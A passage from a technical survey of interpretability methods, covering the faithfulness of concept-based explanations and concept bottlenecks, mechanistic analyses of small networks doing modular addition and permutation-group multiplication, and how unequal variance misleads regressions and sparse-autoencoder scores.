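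Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. They suggest this is partly because most methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, so the concepts describe other images badly. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and Clifford (2025) penalize differences between the model's predictions and the concept-based ones during concept extraction.

The ranking depends partly on how each method defines importance. ConceptSHAP divides an accuracy score among the concepts by the Shapley rule from the chess example, and CRAFT measures how sensitive the output is to each concept. Neither kind of importance was meant to be a weight in a sum of logits, so the two methods' large errors may come as much from the wrong units as from poor concepts. MCD and HU-MCD had an advantage because, according to the supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*,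 their importances came from the model's own last-layer weights, as in ICE's surrogate. The sparse autoencoder had a different advantage, because its five concepts could come from a shared list of 505.

SURF also gave different results from a deletion test that HU-MCD's developers had used to argue that their method was more faithful than MCD. By SURF's measure, HU-MCD is more faithful only when both methods use few concepts, and MCD is more faithful when they use many.

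### Predicting through named concepts

Zhang and colleagues suggested avoiding imperfect fidelity by replacing the model's last layers with the surrogate, so that the explanation exactly describes the system in use. In their tests, this reduced accuracy by 2% to 5% with 30 or more concepts.

Post-hoc concept bottleneck models do something similar with concepts that have names. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, built them in three steps:

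1. For each concept, such as stripes, collect images with and without it, and train a linear probe to tell them apart. The probe's weights are the concept's vector.
2. Score a new image on each concept by projecting its representation onto the vector.
3. Train a weighted sum, with few nonzero weights, that predicts the class from these scores.

A bottleneck with only eight concepts scored 0.947 on skin lesions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.963 for the original network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of everyday images, using a bottleneck reduced accuracy from 70.1% to 52.0%. Adding a second predictor that uses the whole representation raised it to 68.0%, but part of each prediction then bypasses the concepts.

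Step 3 trains weights, so it has the same weakness as the regression on a + 2b and 3a + b. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept vectors with random ones. On CIFAR-100, bottlenecks with real concepts only slightly outperformed those with the same number of random directions. They also proved that if the activations lie in an m-dimensional subspace and the original classifier is linear, m random directions are enough to recover its output exactly. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the "stripes" score measures stripes.

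### When wrong labels give the right map

Concept labels for the images of interest are often unavailable, so many bottlenecks use labels from a vision-language model such as CLIP, which makes mistakes. Schmalwasser and colleagues worked out when a regression on such labels is as good as one on the true labels. Let c be the true label, c̃ the supplied label, ĉ the regression's prediction and δ = c̃ − c the label error. For every activation hⱼ,

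E[(ĉ − c)hⱼ] = E[(ĉ − c̃)hⱼ] + E[δhⱼ]

where E is the average over images. Fitting the regression to the supplied labels makes the first term on the right zero. The regression is also the best fit to the true labels if the left side is zero, which requires E[δhⱼ] = 0 for every activation. In a regression with a constant term, an error with a nonzero average only shifts the constant. The weights are then correct whenever the label errors are uncorrelated with the representation.

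Suppose one activation records whether a picture contains a boat (+1 or −1) and a second, independent activation records whether it contains water in the same way. If the score supplied for "boat" is the true value plus random noise, least squares with enough data gives the boat activation a weight of 1 and the water activation a weight of 0. If the labeller also adds 0.5 when there is water and subtracts 0.5 when there isn't, the water activation gets a weight of 0.5, and more data won't remove it.

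Schmalwasser and colleagues tested bottlenecks on 36 classes of synthetic pictures, which show objects with a known shape, colour and texture. They compared the trained classifier in step 3 with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. If the concept scores measure the concepts they are named after, the correct rule should work.

| Concept labels used for fitting | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, correct rule |
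|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

None of these failures is visible from the trained classifier alone. The second row shows that even correct labels can mislead if they come from the wrong kind of image. Researchers can anticipate this without concept labels for the new images by training another classifier to tell their activations apart from those of the labeled images. The easier it was to separate the activations, the more concept accuracy changed between the two sets, with a correlation above 0.9.

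Randomly flipped labels don't strictly meet the condition, so the 98% with random noise doesn't confirm it. If a quarter of the labels flip, the average label is 0.75 for images with the concept and 0.25 for images without it. The error therefore averages −0.25 with the concept and +0.25 without, so it correlates with any activation that tracks the concept. A better explanation for the 98% is that least squares halves the weights without changing their direction, and 0.5 remains the right cut-off.

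The directions fitted with random label noise had an average cosine similarity of only 0.02 to those fitted with clean labels, and the cause is unclear. The noise may have put weight on quiet directions, as in the birth-year probes. Alternatively, the fitting method may be responsible, since the bottlenecks with labels from CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO scored no higher than 0.05.

The size of the correlation is also not a reliable way to rank labellers. Grounding DINO's errors had the lowest average correlation with the activations (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), yet its concepts did worst under the correct rule. It often missed concepts that were present, and "absent" is usually the right answer when each picture lacks most of the concepts.

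### Before the last layer

SURF requires a linear step from the representation to the output, so it applies only to the last layer. Even an explanation with a perfect score covers only a single weighted sum, whose weights anyone can read from the model. Most of the classifier's computation happens in the earlier layers, which turn pixels into concept scores.

A bad linear fit at an earlier layer could mean that the concepts are wrong or that the model combines them nonlinearly. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that computes the XOR of several independent yes-or-no concepts. Together the concepts determine the output, but no weighted sum of them can reproduce it, and any set that leaves one out predicts it no better than chance. A trained nonlinear surrogate could fit XOR, but it could also make random concepts look good.

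A concept score can also come from the wrong part of the picture. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, studied concept bottleneck models trained on photographs of 200 bird species. The usual training labels are the same for every photograph of a species and disagree with annotators' labels for individual photographs about 18% of the time. A network can therefore predict "curved beak" by recognising the species, without using the beak.

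Classifiers given the annotators' labels for each photograph identified at most 37.5% of the species, while widely used bottlenecks exceed 70%. The labels are noisy, so 37.5% is not a strict upper limit. But when the researchers restricted a network to small patches of the image, the accuracy recoverable from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Some patch-based scores for the body, wings and tail were still based on the head. In another common type of bottleneck, covering the relevant part of the bird barely changed the concept scores.

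## Small networks that do modular addition and group multiplication

Networks that learn a single mathematical operation are small enough to analyze in detail, unlike image classifiers, which are too large for anyone to know exactly which mechanism a surrogate should match. The operation also suggests which auxiliary variables to try. Researchers have still disagreed for years about how these networks work, partly because different mechanisms can produce nearly the same regression results.

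In modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers, a and b, from 0 to p − 1, and gives a logit to every candidate answer c. The correct answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by p, so 8 and 6 give 2 when p is 12. Group multiplication generalizes this to other operations, such as combining two reorderings of five items into one.

### Why sines and cosines

Place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. Numbers that differ by p land on the same point, so the circle takes care of the remainder. The coordinates of the point, cos(wa) and sin(wa), are the auxiliary variables. Trigonometric identities turn them into the coordinates of the sum:

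cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

Trained networks rely on only a few frequencies. This is informative because a weighted sum of these waves and a constant can reproduce any list of p values when all frequencies are included. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that add numbers modulo 31, which allows 15 frequencies. In a network trained in the standard way, keeping about seven frequencies in the input weights was enough to recover 95% of the accuracy.

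### Clock and pizza

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer and concluded that it adds the two angles. Its logits are then sums, over a few frequencies, of

clock logit = cos(w(a + b − c))

which is largest when c is the correct answer. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the clock and found networks that seemed to use another one. These networks average the two points instead of adding their angles. The average is

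cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

so it lies on a line through the centre that depends only on the sum. The possible lines cut the disc into slices like a pizza. The network then has to double the angle, which it can do with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The result is

pizza logit = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is how far the average is from the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both averages fall on the centre and don't distinguish the sums, 8 and 10. A network can handle such pairs by using other frequencies, which put different pairs opposite each other. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one network to a single circle, it answered 32.8% of the questions correctly, and with three circles it answered 91.4% correctly.

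They compared this network, whose attention was fixed, with one whose attention could learn. (Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens.) Besides fitting the formulas, they measured two properties:

- Gradient symmetricity is the similarity between the logit's response to small changes in a's vector and its response to small changes in b's. Averaging treats both vectors alike, but multiplication does not, since the effect of changing one factor depends on the other.
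- Distance irrelevance is the spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. The pizza formula implies a low value.

| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attention ("pizza") | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Learned attention ("clock") | 0.33 | 0.85 |

When the pizza network was restricted to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance of its logits, but the clock formula still explained about 75%.

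### Why the wrong formula explains 81%

The 75% is unsurprising, because the two formulas share most of their variance. Write q for the clock logit and m for the extra factor, so that the pizza logit is m·q. The share of one that a rescaled copy of the other explains is their squared correlation, which is the same in both directions:

1. For every pair a and b, the candidate c runs over all p values, so q goes through the same cycle whatever m is. The average of q is 0 and the average of q² is ½.
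2. The covariance of q and m·q is therefore half the average of m.
3. Their variances are ½ and half the average of m².
4. The squared correlation is (average of m)² / (average of m²).
5. The average of |cos| over a full turn is 2/π, and the average of cos² is ½. This gives (4/π²)/(½) = 8/π², or about 0.81.

Sager and colleagues measured this on artificial logits and found 0.81 in both directions. Two further tests on their trained networks both ruled out the pizza pattern. Adding pizza terms to a regression on clock terms raised the explained variance by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial pizza logits, which is the share that the clock terms miss. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990.

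Judging the clock formula by its R² would have led to the wrong conclusion. The clock terms explained only 57% of the logits' variance in a network trained in the standard way and 42% in one trained with a modified rule, even though the formula described the pattern in both networks better than the alternative did. The formula scored higher on Zhong and colleagues' network, where it was wrong, although the figures are not strictly comparable because they isolated a circle first.

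Sager and colleagues also report that the clock terms, fitted on the training pairs, classified every held-out pair correctly. This result is weaker than it sounds because the surrogate depends only on a + b − c. It therefore ranks the candidates in the same order, relative to the right answer, for every pair, so it must get either all pairs right or all of them wrong.

The fit also doesn't show how the network distributes its computation across neurons. Judging by the sizes of each neuron's outgoing weights, the standard network used the equivalent of 154 of the 256 neurons in its first hidden layer, and the network with the modified rule used 254.

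### Permutations as matrices

A permutation is a reordering of a list. The 120 permutations of five items form a group called S5. They are a group because doing one after another gives a permutation of the same list, one of them leaves the list unchanged, and each can be undone by another. Order matters in S5, since swapping two items and then rotating the list usually gives a different result from rotating first.

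Permutations of five items can be described with matrices, but not with angles. Each permutation has a 5 × 5 matrix, with a 1 in row i and column j if it sends item j to place i, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. An assignment of matrices to group elements with this property is called a representation of the group. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and their entries are the sines and cosines from before.

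Some representations split into smaller ones. Reordering a list of five equal numbers doesn't change it, so the 5 × 5 matrices all leave one direction unchanged. Removing that direction leaves 4 × 4 matrices, the "standard" representation. The "sign" representation sends a permutation to 1 if it consists of an even number of swaps and to −1 if the number is odd. Neither can be split further. S5 has six such representations, not counting the one that sends every permutation to 1.

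A matrix's character is the sum of its diagonal entries. For a 5 × 5 table, this is the number of items that stay in place. The standard character is that number minus 1, so it is 4 for "do nothing" and at most 2 for anything else. The score of a candidate c for the product ab is the character of abc⁻¹, where c⁻¹ undoes c. If c is correct, abc⁻¹ does nothing and the score is at its maximum. For rotations, the same calculation gives 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock logit is also a character.

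### Two characters and 84.8% of the variance

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons on S5 and compared its logits with the six characters. The correlation was 0.767 for the standard character, 0.509 for the sign character and zero for the rest. Different characters are uncorrelated, so their squared correlations with the logits can be added without having to divide shared variance, as was necessary with chess. Together the two characters explained 84.8% of the variance of all 120 logits.

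Chughtai and colleagues then replaced the logits with the fit, and the test loss fell by 70%, which they took as confirmation of their account. But a lower loss doesn't mean closer agreement with the network, as the full-stop vectors in language models showed, and here the drop follows almost entirely from the mathematics. Because no other character contributes, the fit equals the network's logits averaged over all cases that the symmetry of the task makes equivalent. The usual classification loss is convex, so this averaging can't raise the average loss over the full set of inputs, whatever mechanism the network uses.

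The more specific evidence came from inside the network. The weights for the two inputs consisted almost entirely of the same two representations, 93% standard and 7% sign. The neurons fell into separate groups, with 119 for the standard representation, 7 for the sign and 2 that never fired. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network works in three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices for a and b.
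2. It multiplies them, using the ReLUs, to get the matrix for ab.
3. It computes the character of abc⁻¹ for every candidate c.

To support the second step, they showed that a linear map recovers the matrix for ab from the neurons with an error below 10⁻⁸. The matrix for ab made up only 11% of the variance of the standard neurons, while the separate matrices for a and b made up 77%. Removing the separate matrices did not change the loss, but removing the matrix for ab raised it from 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. The network clearly uses information about ab in this form, but the ReLU step remained a black box, so how the network gets that information is unexplained.

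### Cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks of the same design on S5 and examined each neuron's input to the ReLU. For most neurons, the contribution from each input permutation took only a few distinct values. All permutations that shared a certain property, such as sending item 1 to place 5, contributed the same value. These permutations form a coset, which is the set produced by combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group, such as the 24 permutations that leave item 5 where it is.

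A neuron can use cosets to check whether a product sends item 1 to place 5. Give the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4:

1. Find the place to which the right-hand permutation, which acts first, sends item 1. Subtract that place's value.
2. Find the place whose contents the left-hand permutation moves to place 5. Add that place's value.
3. The total is zero exactly when the two places are the same, which is when the product sends item 1 to place 5.

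If the right-hand permutation sends item 1 to place 3 and the left-hand permutation moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5, the total is 0 − 0 = 0. If the left-hand permutation instead moves whatever is in place 2 to place 5, the total is 2 and the neuron fires. The output weights then lower the logits of candidate permutations that send item 1 to place 5. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so a second neuron with the opposite signs has to detect them. Checks for all 25 combinations of item and place identify the product.

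This mechanism involves no matrix multiplication, but it would pass the earlier tests. The 25 facts it checks are the entries of the 5 × 5 table for ab, so a regression can recover the matrix from them. The number of these cosets that contain both ab and c is the number of items that ab and c send to the same place, which is the standard character plus 1. A fit to the logits therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations. Stander and colleagues make the general version of this argument and report no sign of matrix multiplication except in the one-dimensional sign representation.

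They then changed the networks in ways for which the coset account makes a prediction:

| Change | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs to the neurons | 100% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of the left input only | 0% | 22.4 |
| Exchange the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |

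The cancellation survives if both signs are reversed, but not if only one is. The last row is the most striking, because changing a network's nonlinearity after training would normally ruin the network. Here, the change lets every neuron respond to negative totals as well as positive ones, as the coset account requires.

### Corners that change places

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both accounts described the neurons correctly but left out how they work together. In the example above, the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 were arbitrary. Many other values would also cancel for the right products, but if two places had nearly equal values, the neuron's output would be close to zero for wrong products too. The coset account doesn't determine the values or the output weights, and it leaves out the constants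 the network adds to its logits.

Wu and colleagues fill this gap with a geometric picture. The permutations of four items correspond to the ways of moving a tetrahedron that rearrange its corners. For five items, the standard representation similarly rearranges five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues call a set of points that a representation rearranges in this way a ρ-set, after the usual symbol for a representation. Projecting the five points onto a single direction gives the values of the places. A complete circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs of points. Every neuron uses the same direction, and the output weights follow from the same points.

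Chughtai and colleagues had correctly found that each neuron draws on only one representation, and Stander and colleagues that each neuron's inputs are constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues prove that a function with both properties must be a ρ-set projected onto a direction. Their account also explains why networks learn the standard representation more often than another one of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The standard representation needs 25 neurons because its smallest ρ-set has five points, while the other needs 100 because its smallest has ten.

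They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but results consistent with it were only weak support.

### Proofs as a test of understanding

Wu and colleagues instead tested the explanations by how much they shorten a proof. S5 has 120 × 120 = 14,400 input pairs, so a computer can establish a network's accuracy by trying them all. Someone who understands the network should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less work. Their method, which follows earlier work by Gross and colleagues, has four steps:

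1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that works exactly as described.
2. For each input pair, find how far the idealised network's logit for the correct answer exceeds all the others.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the differences between the real network's logits can depart from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the limit in step 3. The real network must be right on all of these.

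Suppose the correct answer leads by 5 in the idealised network. If the limit is 2, the real network must get that pair right, but if the limit is 6, the method guarantees nothing, even if the network is correct. The second step is faster with the ρ-set account because an idealised circuit treats all correct answers alike, so checking one input pair gives the lead for all 14,400.

They applied this to 100 trained networks:

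| Basis of the proof | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Cosets alone | 0% | – |

The middle row averages two very different groups of networks. The ρ-set proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that many did not fit the explanation. In some, the direction of projection varied between neurons, and others lacked some of the 25 pairs. All of these networks still had neurons that matched both earlier descriptions, so a regression on single neurons would have scored them all as understood.

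A tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation because leaving out something important would make the limit in step 3 too large. Failing to get a useful guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is false, since the result also depends on choices made in turning the informal explanation into a proof. Wu and colleagues obtained no useful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone, but they allow that their choices may have been needlessly pessimistic about cosets. The theorem itself concerns only accuracy. The evidence for the mechanism is that assuming it makes a much faster proof possible.

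### One algorithm for modular addition

Later work returned to cosets to explain modular addition. When p is 6, the numbers split into the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}, whose members have the same remainder after division by 3. When p is prime, the only cosets are single numbers and the whole set. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) instead uses approximate cosets, which are numbers that lie close together on the circle at a given frequency. With p = 59 and a frequency of 17, for example, 0, 7, 14 and 21 are neighbours, so a neuron tuned to that frequency responds to them similarly.

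They propose that all the networks follow an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13 is 10. In the approximate version, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of neighbours, and only the correct answer belongs to every group. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p. Their theorem shows that for p = 59, five random frequencies are enough to give at least a 90% chance that the correct logit exceeds every other by a tenth of its own size.

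The evidence again comes from fits with a substitution test. McCracken and colleagues modelled the total input to each neuron as a wave in a plus a wave in b:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are phases, which shift the waves along. In networks without attention, they could replace the neurons in every layer with such fits and keep 100% accuracy. In transformers, this worked for the first layer, but later layers also needed waves in a + b.

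The template covers both clock and pizza because it doesn't specify how a network computes the waves, so it can't be used to determine whether the two are different mechanisms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* also conjectures that approximate cosets will explain networks trained on any group, but tests only modular addition.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that the difference between the clock and the pizza is not real. They prove that the inputs to the first-layer neurons at one frequency can take two shapes. If each neuron has the same phase for a and b, the inputs form the pizza's disc. If the two phases are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring. Under these assumptions, the inputs cannot form the clock's circle. The researchers also examined the clock network that Zhong and colleagues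 had published and found that two directions explained over 99% of the variance of a group of neurons, which formed a disc. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with fixed attention and those with learned attention had almost the same distribution of phases.

### What the phases do

The phases also determine which formula fits the logits. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. The network adds the vectors for a and b before the first layer. Each neuron's input and output weights followed a single wave almost perfectly. The output phase was twice the input phase, and the phases of neurons with the same frequency were spread evenly around the circle. He, Wang and colleagues show that this even spread cancels the noise in the signals from single neurons, much as a majority vote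 would.

The logits follow from these three facts. A neuron with phase φ computes ReLU(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)) and passes it to candidate c with weight cos(wc + 2φ).

1. The sum inside the ReLU equals 2cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).
2. The first factor is the same for every neuron, so it only sets the size of the response, which is proportional to |cos(w(a − b)/2)|.
3. Averaged over evenly spread phases, the output weights keep only the part of the response that varies with 2φ. That part is proportional to cos(w(a + b) + 2φ), and its average product with cos(wc + 2φ) is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)).

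The result is the pizza logit up to a constant. Suppose instead that every neuron has independent phases φ for a and φ′ for b, with φ + φ′ as its output phase. The size of the response then depends on w(a − b) + φ − φ′, and the average size is the same for every pair (a, b). The extra factor therefore disappears, leaving exactly the clock logit.

So a network can produce perfect clock logits without multiplying the two inputs, even though that multiplication was supposed to define the clock algorithm. This may be why Sager and colleagues found no sign of the pizza algorithm in their networks, which received a and b through separate weights. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found independent phases in networks of that kind.

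The published clock network remains a harder case. Its neurons have the disc associated with equal phases, but its distance irrelevance is 0.85, compared with 0.17 for the pizza network, and its gradients are far less symmetric. The two networks may share a first layer but use it differently. The early regressions identified the right frequencies and mostly the right pattern in the logits, but neither the frequencies nor the pattern depends on whether a neuron's two phases are equal.

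## Features that are used equally but explain unequal variance

A network can perform two tasks perfectly even though one accounts for ten times as much of the variance in its activations as the other. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann demonstrated this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), using networks that had to report several independent features of each input. A feature with little variance fully determines one of the network's two answers, whereas in the belief-state network the directions with the least variance could be decoded but had no effect on the output.

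### An easy question and a hard one

The simplest of these networks receives a list of ones and zeros and answers two yes-or-no questions about it. The easy question is whether a particular input is 1. The list contains four copies of that input so that both questions involve four entries. The hard question is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. As with XOR, a linear regression on the inputs explains none of the variance in the hard question's answer. The remaining inputs are random and irrelevant to both questions.

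The last hidden layer has 64 activations, and the network computes each answer from a weighted sum of them. After training, it answered both questions correctly on every held-out input. The researchers then ran an encoding regression for each feature, with that feature as the only predictor. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the same experiments, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard feature around 5%. Unlike the chess features, these two are independent by design, so they have no shared variance to divide between them.

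The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the network had fully learned the easy task, and it grew fastest while the network was learning the hard one.

To check that the network used both features, Lampinen and colleagues subtracted the regression's vector for "no" from its vector for "yes" for each feature. Moving the activations far enough along the easy feature's vector flipped the easy answer for every test input and left every hard answer unchanged. Moving them along the hard feature's vector had the reverse effect, except when the edit was extremely large.

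Smaller edits were enough to flip the hard answers, as expected from the variances. If "yes" and "no" are equally common and their vectors differ by d, the feature contributes ‖d‖²/4 to the variance. A feature with ten times the variance therefore has a difference vector √10 (about 3.2) times as long. The output layer can compensate for a shorter vector with larger weights.

### Learning order and inequivalent codes

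The gap arises partly because the network learns the easy feature first. When the researchers trained the network on the hard question before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature soon explained more variance than the hard one again. Training on the easy question first made little difference, since the network learns it first anyway.

The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, two hidden activations are enough to compute the XOR of two inputs, x and y, and the table shows two possible codes. In code A, the activations are "x or y" and "x and y", and XOR is the first minus the second. In code B, they are "x but not y" and "y but not x", and XOR is their sum.

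| x, y | XOR | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

If the four inputs are equally common, each code has a total variance of 3/8, and regression on XOR accounts for 1/8. The R² is therefore only 1/3, even if the network uses these activations only for XOR. Code A gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same vector, while code B gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same vector. Each code distinguishes the pair that the other merges, so no formula can convert one code into the other. By contrast, all the natural codes for an easy feature are linear transformations of one another.

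The researchers replaced the single variable for the hard feature with 16 variables, one for each pattern of its four inputs, to allow for different codes. Any function of those inputs is a weighted sum of the 16 variables. In the XOR example, the equivalent change raises R² from 1/3 to 1. In the trained networks, the gap remained large when the network had learned both features together. It vanished only when the researchers also trained the hard feature first. In that case, some hard features explained slightly more variance than the easy one.

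This correction can overstate the variance due to the hard feature. Before any training, the 16 variables already explained more variance than the easy feature did, so the variance they explain includes traces of the raw inputs that the network may never use. The correction also requires knowing which inputs matter, which is rarely possible outside an artificial task.

### Prevalence, position and architecture

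How often a feature occurs also affects how much variance it explains. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to output two easy and two hard features, with one of each present in 50% of the inputs and the other in 10%. The networks output all four perfectly, but the rare features explained less variance than common ones of the same difficulty. The researchers suggest that the network learns common features earlier because more of the training examples contain them. Part of the difference, however, follows from how variance is calculated. A feature that is present with probability p and shifts the activations by a fixed vector d contributes p(1 − p)‖d‖² to the variance, which is 0.25‖d‖² for a common feature and 0.09‖d‖² for a rare one. The rare feature would therefore explain only 36% as much variance even if it shifted the activations just as far.

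In transformers that read a string of letters and then wrote eight answers one at a time, the features reported earlier generally explained more variance. This held in the part of the network that writes the answers, where each answer has its own vector, so the features did not have to share one. The number of possible answers also affected how much variance a feature explained. In networks trained on English sentences, for example, the identity of a noun explained far more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural.

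Easy features do not always dominate a representation. Image networks without shortcuts between layers represented an object's colour more strongly than its shape. ResNets, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, favoured shape, although they too learned colour first. When each property had only two categories and the picture included two irrelevant objects, the ResNets favoured colour and texture. In the simple network, combining some training methods with dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, produced a slight bias towards the hard feature. Because architecture, image content and training method all affect these biases, no single correction factor can convert a feature's explained variance into its importance.

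### Principal components and comparisons between networks

Simplifying the network by keeping only its highest-variance directions removes the hard feature first. With the top two principal components, one of the trained networks still answered every easy question correctly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard questions. A plot of the first two components shows two distinct clusters, one for each easy answer, and no sign of the hard feature. Each easy feature added to the task moved the hard feature about one component lower in the variance ranking.

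Representational similarity analysis compares two networks by measuring the distance between each network's vectors for every pair of inputs, then correlating the two sets of distances. In the XOR example, the squared distance is 1 in both codes for four of the six pairs of inputs. For the pair (0, 0) and (1, 1), it is 2 in code A and 0 in code B. For (0, 1) and (1, 0), it is 0 in code A and 2 in code B. The correlation is exactly −1, so two networks that compute the same function perfectly would appear as different as possible.

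The trained networks showed a milder version of this. According to Lampinen and colleagues, a network trained on both the easy and the hard question looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on several hard questions resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy questions about the same inputs. The 2024 experiments gave similar results when the researchers measured angles between vectors instead of distances.

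This also matters for regressions that predict one system's activations from another's. Neuroscientists often judge a model of the brain by comparing its predictions of a person's brain activity with predictions made from other people's brains. They treat the accuracy of the predictions from other people's brains as the best any model could achieve. Lampinen and colleagues warn that if two brains compute the same feature with inequivalent codes, this ceiling is too low, and a model could reach it and still lack the feature.

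### Computing on encrypted numbers

In the most extreme case, a system uses a variable at every step but a regression on that variable explains almost nothing. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting them. A simple scheme hides a bit m, which is 0 or 1, in the number

c = m + 2r + pq

where p is a secret odd number, r is a small random number and q is a large random one. To decrypt c, divide it by p and check whether the remainder is odd. Let p be 101:

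1. Encrypt a 1 with r = 3 and q = 7, which gives 1 + 6 + 707 = 714.
2. Encrypt another 1 with r = 2 and q = 12, which gives 1 + 4 + 1,212 = 1,217.
3. Add the two encrypted numbers to get 1,931. Dividing by 101 leaves 12, which is even, so the decrypted answer is 0. This is the XOR of 1 and 1.
4. Multiply them instead to get 868,938. Dividing by 101 leaves 35, which is odd, so the decrypted answer is 1. This is "1 and 1".

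XOR and "and" are enough to build any logical calculation, as long as the random parts stay small compared with p. The hard question in the network above, whether the sum of four bits is odd, takes only three additions of encrypted numbers. But the random term pq makes up nearly all the variance of c, so an encoding regression on m has an R² close to zero. A linear probe also fails, because m can be recovered only from the remainder after division by p.

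The encryption example shows that a poor linear fit cannot prove that a system doesn't use a variable, though nobody suggests that trained networks encrypt their activations. Lampinen and colleagues point out that computing on encrypted data is too slow for many practical uses, and that similar computational demands may favor simpler codes in brains and networks.

### A direction that holds 99.9% of the variance

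Unequal variance can also make a surrogate look much better than it is. This can happen with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a long learned list. Researchers often score them by explained variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained them on a middle layer of the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, allowing 64 directions per token. The autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance.

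Language models have a few very large activations, called massive activations, which occur at certain tokens, often the first in a text, and draw attention from other tokens. McCoy and colleagues rescaled these activations before fitting their surrogates. In this layer, massive activations put 99.888% of the variance along a single direction, so a surrogate that reproduced only that direction would have an R² of 0.99888.

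To derive the score for everything except the dominant direction, let w be that direction's share of the variance and let U = 1 − R² be the unexplained share.

1. Split the error vector into a part along the dominant direction and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, their squared lengths add up to the total squared error.
2. Let U₁ be the unexplained share of the variance along the dominant direction and U₂ the unexplained share of the variance outside it. Then U = w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂.
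3. The autoencoders rebuild the dominant direction so accurately that it contributes less than 0.3% of the total error, so the first term is negligible.
4. This leaves U₂ ≈ U/(1 − w).

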